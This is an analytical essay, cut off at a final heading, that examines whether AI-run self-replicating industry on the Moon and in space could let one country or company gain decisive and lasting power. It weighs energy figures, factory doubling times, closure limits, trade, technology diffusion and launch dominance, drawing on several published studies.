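# Space expansion as a route to decisive and permanent power

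## The argument and the background it needs

Some researchers who study advanced AI think that industry in space could settle who holds power on Earth. In their scenario, a country or company uses AI to run mines and factories in space, which then build more mines and factories with little or no human labour. This self-replicating industry could use far more sunlight and raw material than Earth offers. Whoever built one first might end up with more productive capacity than everyone else combined, and might keep that lead permanently.

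That prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let an actor "achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a country could hold such an advantage for a century without conquering anybody. Writers who apply the term to space mostly have in mind a leader that outgrows its rivals.

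*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a nation or company could turn a temporary technological lead into total dominance by being the first to take resources in space. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that seizing the solar system's resources could make a temporary economic lead permanent, though he is less sure that it could create such a lead. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, divides the contest into control of Earth, which an actor wins through superior AI or self-replicating machines; control of the solar system, won through a Dyson swarm (a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun); and control of the galaxy, won by reaching other stars first. Stone guesses that the contest for Earth settles about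 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the solar system settles nearly all the rest.

Underneath these versions lies a chain of five claims:

1. AI makes self-replicating industry possible.
2. That industry grows fast in space.
3. A head start becomes a dominant share of what there is to own.
4. The share gives its holder power over Earth.
5. The position lasts.

Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a good case for fast-growing factories falls well short of a good case for permanent rule. The evidence on factories comes from engineering, the evidence on shares from economics, and the evidence on the remaining claims from military strategy and politics.

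### The energy at stake

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts; UNLV's *solar constant*, a physics page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives 3.828 × 10²⁶. Very little of that reaches Earth, and the fraction takes one line of geometry. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². So the share is

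*R*² / 4*d*² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion, the same share that Australia's weather service gives in the Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. Multiplying by the Sun's output gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's supply of energy for human use in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). Over the roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, that averages about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

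| | Power in watts | Multiple of human use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |

MacAskill and Moorhouse state Earth's share of the Sun's output as around two-billionths, which is more than four times too high. They may have confused "one part in two billion" with "two parts in a billion". The error doesn't affect their argument, and they are right about their other main figure, that capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would give about two billion times present energy use.

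The middle row of the table shows how much an economy could grow on Earth alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times the energy people use now. A rival who stayed on Earth could therefore grow for a good while before the lack of space resources began to hold it back. Earth does eventually limit growth, and switching from sunlight to nuclear fusion would not remove that limit, because the heat would warm the planet. Fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm it by about 25°C.

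### Machines that build machines

Industry cannot multiply by itself today because it needs people to install, run and repair its machines, and the supply of people grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI and dexterous robots could remove this limit by doing almost all skilled work, from extracting materials to assembling robots and building power plants. They name two main barriers, control and cost. Control means getting a robot to move and adapt as flexibly as a person does. In early 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of someone extremely drunk, but noted that the robots were improving quickly.

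AI has advanced a great deal since then, most visibly in work done on a computer. In late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. These abilities are directly relevant to designing a factory, but less so to keeping one running in abrasive dust when the nearest technician is on another world.

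No industry in space reproduces itself yet, and the closest efforts are still plans. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors it intends to build lunar factories that would turn local raw materials into AI satellites. NASA plans to set up power, cargo transport and communications for a Moon base between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base livable after that. Musk has told investors that robot-staffed lunar factories would allow growth to "1,000 times the economy of Earth", measured in the intelligence launched to space. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Starship, the rocket meant to carry the equipment, was still making test flights at the time.

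Under the SpaceX plan, the chips would come from Earth. Engineers measure an industry's independence by its closure, the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without imports. Because chips weigh almost nothing, a lunar factory could reach 99% closure and still stop growing a few months after someone on Earth stopped sending them.

### Doubling times and head starts

Growth is exponential when the amount added in each period is proportional to the amount already there, as with machines that build machines. Its speed can be measured by its doubling time. In Davidson's example, a company owns $1 trillion of machinery that copies itself once a month. After nine months, the company owns $512 trillion of machinery (1 × 2⁹), more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world.

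Now give the company a rival with the same trillion dollars and the same machines, starting three months late. When the leader has $512 trillion, the rival has doubled six times and has $64 trillion. The ratio is eight to one and it stays there for as long as both keep doubling, so the leader holds 89% of the total. Slow the doubling time to a year, though, and the same three-month delay leaves the leader only 19% ahead, with 54% of the total. A head start has no fixed value in months. What counts is how many doublings fit inside it. (If growth is superexponential, meaning that its rate rises as the economy gets larger, the gap widens as well.)

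Much therefore depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it vary enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the one to three years it now takes to build a high-tech factory or a power plant. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and put three-quarters of their capacity into doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. A calculation from robot prices gives a shorter time. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $50,000-a-year employee might bring in $250,000 a year against $25,000 of running costs, and so pay for itself in under six months. As an outer limit on speed, they cite fruit flies, which can double their mass in less than a week.

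These figures are all for Earth. Factories on the Moon or an asteroid would avoid planning permission and land prices, but they would face long supply lines, radiation and the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum, and nobody has run one long enough to know which effect is larger. Human energy use would have to double about 13 times from its present level to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 times to match the Sun's output. Those doublings would take about 44 years at one a year, or less than four years at one a month, provided that materials, transport and cooling keep up throughout.

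Fast industrial growth does not guarantee a dominant share of space resources. Davidson acknowledges that a country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the solar system, particularly if other countries could see that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy, which would give them strong reason to expand into space too. Its share would rise well above 60% only if taking space resources had some winner-takes-all feature, and he leaves open whether it does.

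### Getting off Earth

The difficulty of leaving Earth is one candidate for such a feature. A satellite in orbit is falling, but it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it at the same rate. In low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, this requires a speed of nearly 8 kilometres a second. To escape, a spacecraft has to go fast enough to coast away and never fall back. Ignoring the air, that speed is about 11 kilometres a second from Earth's surface and 2.4 from the Moon's. Because energy rises with the square of speed, lifting a kilogram clear of the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth, which is much of the attraction of building things on the Moon.

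A spacecraft that has only just escaped Earth still moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, as Earth does, on a path close to Earth's. Any path around the Sun is called a heliocentric orbit. Solar collectors in heliocentric orbit can have sunlight uninterrupted by night or weather, and there is room for vastly more of them than around Earth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in a note that this geography favours whoever leaves first, since followers must still climb out of Earth's gravity while an industry already in space holds the "upper ground". The leader had to make the same climb, so gravity alone gives it no advantage. The leader gains one once its industry grows from material already in space, while a latecomer still has to lift its seed, the first set of equipment, from the ground. The latecomer also has to pass through low orbits that someone else might block. *Could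 space debris block access to outer space* considers an actor who leaves first and then fills those orbits with wreckage.

Much of today's access to space depends on SpaceX, which says it has launched over 80% of all mass to orbit each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX also owns a leading AI laboratory, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* suggests this combination could concentrate power.

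### Power on Earth, and keeping it

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an actor that owned 99% of the industry in the solar system could dominate everyone else without fighting, and even without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Russia was never the only great power, and in 1905 it lost a war to Japan, a far smaller country.

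The leader would also have to turn energy collected near the Sun into power on Earth. Goods and computing give it leverage only over people who want to buy them. Weapons are more direct, but several states have nuclear arsenals that could presumably still reach the leader's citizens and launch sites. With a large enough industrial lead, though, the leader might be able to build missile defences that made those arsenals useless. Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, so his economics cannot settle whether expanding into space would bring decisive power.

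He gives the clearest reason to think the position would last. A leader in technology eventually reaches the limits of what technology can do, so its growth stops and the others catch up, but a lead in resources can last. If a country produces 90% of world output when it takes 90% of the solar system, rivals can later copy all its techniques and still have only the remaining 10% to use them on.

Even if that argument is right about the property, the people who hold it could still be replaced. Russia kept most of its territory through two changes of regime in the twentieth century, but the tsars and the Communist Party both lost power. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could end this sort of turnover, because a regime could keep copying one loyal AI system unchanged instead of winning over each new generation of officials. The writer Holden Karnofsky, quoted in *Space governance* by the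 careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, goes further and says that whoever runs the expansion might fix the values of distant settlements for "many billions of years". No institution has lasted for even a millionth of that time, so the claim rests on reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It does not specify whether a company may keep what it mines there, and the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws allowing this.

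## A lunar factory that builds copies of itself

Engineers worked out how self-replicating industry might start on the Moon long before anyone had an AI that could run it. In the summer of 1980, NASA held a study at the University of Santa Clara in California, where one team designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from the surrounding soil. About thirty years later, a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed reaching the same goal with a much smaller first shipment.

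### A 100-tonne seed

The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine can, in principle, build a copy of itself. One of his models was a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape, picks up parts until it finds the ones it needs, joins them into a second robot, gives that robot a copy of the tape and switches it on. The robot is supplied with its parts, as NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its own.

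Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the NASA design would work. A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon, and its robots put up temporary solar panels and level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to form a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots strip the soil around the edge and carry it to chemical plants, which use acid to separate out metals and other materials. Workshops cast and laser-cut these into parts, and assembly robots turn the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts. The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across, and it grows outwards.

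The factory takes a year to set up, then makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy. The team assumed both figures rather than calculating them. It picked 100 tonnes as a trial value between earlier estimates, partly because NASA's former administrator had been using it in speeches, and picked one year for similar reasons. The team's equipment list adds up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers "only crude estimates".

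The growth figures need some care too. If each factory builds its copies alone, the number of factories *N* after *T* years follows

*T* = 1 + log₂ *N*,

which gives 512 factories after ten years. If all of them work together on the next copy, *N* factories finish it in 1/*N* of a year, and the formula becomes

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

That gives about 12,400 factories after ten years, because each new one starts helping as soon as it is complete. The study's best-known result, an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, assumes this perfect cooperation. Those ten years are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. In calendar time, the number of factories doubles every two years if each factory builds its copies alone, and about every 17 months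 if they all cooperate.

### Starting with less

The later plan, which first appeared in 2013, begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes sending five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would operate remotely.

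This set can only build a cruder one, made of alloys so poor that the equipment has to be 2.5 times as heavy. The crude set builds a slightly better one, and so on through six generations, each lasting two years in the main version of the model. Metzger and colleagues compare the early lunar machines to those of the 1700s and expect them to catch up with modern industry in a few decades, since people on Earth already know how it works. Earth supplies the electronics at first, but the lunar factory makes 90% of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth.

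| | NASA | Metzger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First shipment | 100 tonnes | 7.7 tonnes |
| Total sent from Earth | 100 tonnes, plus any imported parts | 12 to 41 tonnes, or 83 with slow robots |
| Time per copy or generation | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | 2 years |
| Closure | 100% as designed, though 90–95% might be cheaper | Rises to 100% by the sixth generation |

The total mass depends on the speed chosen for the printers. At full speed, Earth sends 41 tonnes and the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment. At half speed, Earth sends 12 tonnes, but the Moon ends up with only 156 tonnes.

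The result depends heavily on printer speed and the availability of solar power. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial machines of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take ten years. They sensibly suggest casting most parts in moulds instead, but they did not model a foundry. Cutting the share of time that solar power is available from 70% to 40% shrinks the final industry more than tenfold.

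Their most dramatic figures come from extending the curve. If energy use triples every year after the fifth generation, which means doubling in less than eight months, lunar and asteroid industry overtakes the United States in 11 years and is a million times larger 12 years after that. On this basis they warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power". The lead would be perpetual only if the followers grew no faster. If the leader doubled every year, a rival that started four years late but doubled every eight months would catch up eight years after starting, assuming both still had room to grow.

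They are more cautious about money, and leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying the remote operators. They estimate that launching the 12-tonne version to low Earth orbit would cost about half a billion dollars. Delivery to the lunar surface costs far more. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* cites a current figure of $1 million per kilogram, or $12 billion for 12 tonnes. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a crewed lunar outpost and the development of the industry's hardware would together take less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, an amount that several governments or companies could afford.

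### The last five per cent

A factory with 95% closure still imports 50 tonnes for every 1,000 tonnes it builds. At a million dollars a kilogram, shipping those 50 tonnes costs $50 billion.

If the factory grows exponentially, so do the imports it needs. At 95% closure, a 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes of imports for its first doubling and 2,560 for its tenth. If rockets can land a mass *L* each year and the factory imports a share *m* of what it builds, it can build at most *L*/*m* a year. With 100 tonnes of landings a year and 95% closure, that limit is 2,000 tonnes. A factory that starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year reaches the limit in its sixth year, and after that it adds only 2,000 tonnes a year, however big it gets. Once it weighs 20,000 tonnes, the next doubling takes a decade.

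Raising closure to 99% lifts the ceiling to 10,000 tonnes a year, which buys only about two more years of exponential growth. To keep doubling, the industry must either reach full closure or have launches from Earth that double along with it. (This dependence is also what makes imported parts a possible point of control for anyone trying to prevent a breakout.)

Chips are the best-known problem. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the 7.7 tonnes of equipment that Metzger and colleagues would send first. A lunar industry that made everything except electronics would therefore have roughly 95% closure. Making chips takes extremely pure materials, dust-free rooms and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The plan includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the first shipment, largely to put up the buildings for making chips.

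Motors are also hard to make, because they usually contain copper wire and lunar soil contains only about 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up just 1% of a machine's mass, and the refinery recovered 93% of the copper in the soil, each tonne of machine would require about 750 tonnes of soil. Designers could switch to aluminium, which makes up nearly 7% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and accept bulkier motors. The bearings would still need precise grinding and hard alloys.

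Most lubricants, seals and insulation contain carbon. According to *Self Replicating Machines 2*, a set of lecture slides from Carleton University, lunar soil contains about 124 parts per million of carbon, so getting a kilogram takes about eight tonnes of soil. Metzger and colleagues would get their carbon from the ice near the Moon's poles, but they describe that ice as limited and want to move the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible.

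The 1980 team calculated how much soil a factory must process per tonne of machinery. If the machinery contained the same 84 elements as American industry, full closure would take about 3,000 tonnes of soil. A simplified factory using 18 elements would need 45 tonnes. In both cases, 14 tonnes or less was enough to exceed 90% closure. Most of the processing is needed for the last few per cent, and the best way to reduce it is to design machines from elements that are abundant on the Moon.

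Filling one gap can also open others, since a machine that makes bearings has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary say that for this process to end, each part must require, on average, fewer than one new kind of part to make it. Earth's economy as a whole meets this condition. Nobody knows how small an economy can be and still meet it, and a 100-tonne factory would be a very small one.

### What people have built

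The NASA team proposed four tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy does the same. In the second, the robot assembles other useful products. In the third, it makes the parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, it starts from raw soil. No machine has passed the fourth test.

Industry has done parts of the first two well for decades. Simple devices that copied themselves in special surroundings existed by the end of the 1950s. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising production worth about $70 million a year. Such a plant still relies on von Neumann's sea of parts, because the rest of the economy supplies its steel, chips and electricity.

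Work on lunar soil has been slower. NASA tested basic equipment for extracting oxygen in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010, and engineers have field-tested robotic excavators and pavers. *Are self replicating machines feasible* describes a 72-kilogram package that would have extracted water and oxygen on the Moon in 2020, but NASA cancelled the mission in 2018. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, said in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, a case for American industry in space, lists more than a dozen firms working on mining, materials and construction, but concedes that their capabilities "still need to mature". He puts NASA's spending on using space resources at less than 2% of the $8.3 billion a year for Artemis, its programme for returning people to the Moon.

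Each of these projects covers one step, usually with people nearby to clear a jam, but a growing factory has to run all the steps together. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a recent simulation of such a factory by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. The simulated factory starts with 1.5 tonnes of equipment, including a nuclear reactor, and its central hub builds simple 15-kilogram robots. Under optimistic assumptions, 95% of each robot's mass comes from the Moon. Processors, precision sensors, seals and the best bearings still come from Earth.

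Growth was gradual over the simulated 180 days. The hub built nine robots with 40 kilowatts of electricity, but none in the first month with 20 to 30 kilowatts. A shortage of potassium, which the batteries need, stopped production even when iron and aluminium were piling up. In one run the hub kept working and produced six robots, but motors failed faster than usual and nothing could recover the broken machines, so the number still working fell to zero. Even the successful runs fall short of self-replication. The hub can't build another hub, so it adds robots at a steady rate and growth is linear.

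### Wear, heat and poor ore

Repair matters because a machine adds to growth only if it makes more than its own mass before it breaks. If copying takes two years and the equipment lasts two years, the factory only replaces itself. Metzger and colleagues allow for this by retiring nearly all equipment after each generation, so their projected growth doesn't depend on durable machines. But robots would still have to keep everything running for those two years in abrasive dust, hard radiation and wide temperature swings.

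Heat looks more manageable. A factory in a vacuum can't cool itself with air or river water, so it has to radiate its heat away. Radiating the NASA seed's 1.7 megawatts at room temperature would take about 4,000 square metres of radiator in the shade, roughly a third of the area of the factory floor. The radiators would make every copy heavier and slower to build, and would add pumps and seals to the list of difficult parts, but they wouldn't limit the number of copies.

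Poor ore is a more serious problem on the Moon than on Earth, where water and volcanic activity have concentrated metals such as copper into rich deposits. Difficult mining would also slow a lunar factory more than an automated economy on Earth, because the factory must dig hundreds of tonnes of soil for a tonne of machinery. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that mining is only about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow an automated economy.

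### How fast industry could double

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has the best evidence on doubling times for industry on Earth. He uses 2017 government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Assuming that robots can replace all human labour, he applies a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. At that rate, it would double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would double in somewhat less than two years. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

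He expects a slower start, with total production taking several years to double the first time, because few robots exist today and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Denain and Rivière similarly argue in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories would still have to build each one. Tasks that robots can't do would also slow growth, though Binder thinks only slightly. If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, moving workers to it from the other nineteen could support a twentyfold expansion.

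*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a more sceptical case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In the paper's worked example, computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The numbers behind those dates are badly wrong. The example puts the whole world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10²² operations a year, but a single leading AI chip can do about 3 × 10²². About 30 million such chips would provide enough computing for the physical work that the example puts 92 years away. The paper is right that physical tasks could hold back growth long after AI has mastered office work, but it gives no reason to expect a delay of decades.

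Other researchers expect much faster growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose estimate from robot prices pointed to doubling in months, also note that duckweed doubles in under 48 hours and one bacterium in under ten minutes. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world*, discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would impose. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines replicate on their own, and finally factories build things atom by atom. Weekly doubling presumably belongs to the last phase, since a steelworks takes more than a week to build. The comparison with living things also makes machine replication look easier than it is, because duckweed floats in water that already contains its nutrients in usable form, much as von Neumann's robot floated among its parts.

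A fully automated economy on Earth could credibly double in one to three years. This estimate follows from measured purchases and ordinary construction times, provided that robots can do the work. Doubling in a few months would require much faster manufacturing than today's, and doubling in a week would require machines that nobody knows how to build.

Every doubling time for lunar industry is still an assumption. The NASA team chose its replication time, and Metzger and colleagues chose the length of their generations. Two years is a reasonable target for a mature industry with full closure, but a young one could grow only as fast as rockets could deliver chips and robots could repair motors. Even if two rivals both doubled every two years, the leader would need a head start of nearly seven years to be ten times as large as the other.

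## One country outgrows the rest of the world

If every country's industry doubled at the same speed, no country would gain on the others, however short the doubling time. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson finds two conditions under which one country could still pull so far ahead that it produced nearly everything. Growth might speed up as an economy gets larger, or a country might take resources that nobody owns yet, most of them in space. Davidson considers these conclusions tentative.

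### Why size might matter

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If American output is eight times British output and both keep growing at the same rate, the ratio will still be eight to one a century later.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, could end this pattern if it also had robots to do physical work. Today a country that gets richer can buy more machines but can't buy more people. With AGI, it could use its output to make chips and robots that serve as extra workers. These would produce more output, and some would do research that made the next ones better. Growth would then be superexponential. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

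His model of this process is the hyperbolic equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, and *k* sets the overall speed. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate *kY*, so one with twice the output grows twice as fast. When *t* reaches 1/*kY*₀, the bottom of the fraction is zero and output is infinite. No real economy could get there, so the equation can hold only until a shortage of energy, materials or new ideas slows growth down.

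If two economies that don't trade with each other start at 60 and 40, with the same *k*, the larger one reaches infinity when *t* = 1/(60*k*). By then the smaller one has only tripled, to 40 / (1 − 40/60) = 120.

| Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the gap between the leader and its rival opens late. The leader has to grow about 200-fold to hold 99% of total output, and if growth stalls after the leader has grown fourfold, it holds only 75%. A smaller initial lead takes even longer to widen. If the leader starts with 51% of output and the rival with 49%, the rival grows more than 25-fold before the leader's output becomes infinite.

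The model also treats total output as a measure of how advanced a country is. India's economy is several times the size of Switzerland's, but Swiss industry is more sophisticated. The equation therefore describes a contest between two advanced economies with similar machines better than it describes the world as a whole.

### Trade and suppliers

Small countries keep up with large ones today partly because trade lets them draw on everyone's output. If the United States produced 25% of the world's output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. A country with that share could cut off trade or accept only deals that preserved its lead.

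If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 73%, well over half. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. Large shifts have happened before, as when Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. But that rise took 400 years and didn't last. By Davidson's figures, Britain now produces about 3% of world output.

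An alliance might start with more than half of world output. Davidson says the United States and its allies already have that much, but his rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%. In the hyperbolic model, a lead that thin is nearly useless, because the rest of the world would grow about 50-fold before the alliance pulled far ahead. The alliance would need a further advantage, such as getting AGI earlier.

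Even a country with most of the world's output would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing chips, and an American industry without these machines would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy later doubled every year or every week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

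This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader's output falls to a third, while the rest of the world, which kept more of the essential suppliers, falls only to half. A lead of 60 to 40 then becomes a tie at 20 each. Suppliers with a monopoly could also demand much of the profit, or wait a few months and work with the runner-up. The leader might respond by buying such a company or hiring away its engineers, but building a replacement from scratch would use up some of its head start. Davidson is right that a determined country could absorb the losses from becoming self-sufficient, but he makes those losses look more predictable than they are.

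### Copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy techniques that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, made similar systems easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with extra computing.

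A country with most of the world's output can handle problems with trade and suppliers by accepting a temporary loss. To stop its technology from spreading, its government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. If an American company sells a robot factory to a German one, both companies gain, and German engineers learn to build such factories. Neither company has a reason to treat that learning as a loss. A government determined to dominate would have to ban the sale, which would make Americans poorer and shut out a friendly democracy.

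Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. For example, American AI might direct German workers as they build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more and might also instruct its AI not to help customers copy its technology.

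He sees two ways in which a leader might block diffusion anyway. A small group that seized power in a coup could use obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, and ban whatever trade it liked. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips and try to outgrow authoritarian countries. (Authoritarian governments may be better placed to force industry to expand, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that followed.)

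Some critics think Davidson overstates how much diffusion matters, because people copy at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. If a rival spent a year taking a robot apart to learn how to build it, the design would be long obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also become harder, since a laboratory run by AI would employ few people for a spy to recruit.

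Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. So the disagreement is about how far behind the followers' AI would be, and for how long. He concedes that a six-month gap could be too large to close while AI was improving at its fastest. But he expects progress to slow eventually, which would let followers obtain equally good AI before most of the industrial growth took place.

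Slow industrial growth supports Davidson on that point. If industry on Earth doubles once every year or two, as Binder's calculations suggest, a six-month lead in AI ends before the leader's industry has doubled. For the critics to be right, factories would have to copy themselves in weeks, or the leader would have to use its brief advantage to sabotage everyone else's AI.

### Who gets left behind next

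An alliance that outgrows the rest of the world also shows its members how some of them could outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After six rounds among the original 51, two people would have nearly everything. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no group try it.

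Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people do when they stage coups. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that would not justify turning on one another. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing.

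The reply about government works only while the government is stronger than the companies and people who own the country's AI. If a few owners controlled most of the country's robots, they might see little reason to keep supporting everyone else in the country, and the government might be unable to make them. A country is still more likely than an alliance to stay united, but AI could weaken the institutions that hold it together.

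Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it coordinated well and made a great effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether it would make that effort, and whether the effort would take it past 90% of world output.

### Dividing up space

A country could become dominant by taking unclaimed resources, even if growth never became superexponential. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents as examples, but solar energy in space is by far the largest. His argument depends on how countries divide that energy.

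If countries claim space resources in proportion to their output, a temporary lead becomes permanent, because followers can copy the leader's technology but not its resources. The size of the permanent lead depends on when they divide space. Suppose two countries have equal resources on Earth, but one has better technology and for a while produces 90% of all output. If both stay on Earth, copying eventually returns their shares of output to 50% each. If they divide the solar system at the leader's peak, the leader's share stays at about 90%. If they divide it earlier, when output is split 60 to 40, the leader's share stays at about 60%.

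Only a winner-takes-all contest would enlarge the lead. Davidson thinks such a contest is plausible but leaves the question open. He adds that the leader might weaken other countries' resistance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

Output may also be the wrong measure of how much each country could take. The earliest claims would depend on rockets. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) covers the possibility that SpaceX's Starship will give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. If so, a country with a quarter of world output could take nearly all the early sites, even without any unusual advantage once in space. The episode also covers advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, and material that doesn't have to be launched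 from Earth.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that if a leader filled useful orbits with data centres and claimed the best lunar sites, a rival's equivalent build would cost $49–73 billion more. That would add only 5–7% to a project of about $1 trillion, and a country that believed its independence was at stake would surely pay it.

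They give a 10% chance that power in space mirrors power on Earth, and an 85% chance that the leader gains a large advantage that a well-funded rival could still overcome. They give a 5% chance of a decisive advantage, which in their scenario requires the leader to stop rivals' rockets by force. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the other routes to a decisive advantage that they consider plausible, such as simply starting early with machines that double quickly.

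### What a head start is worth

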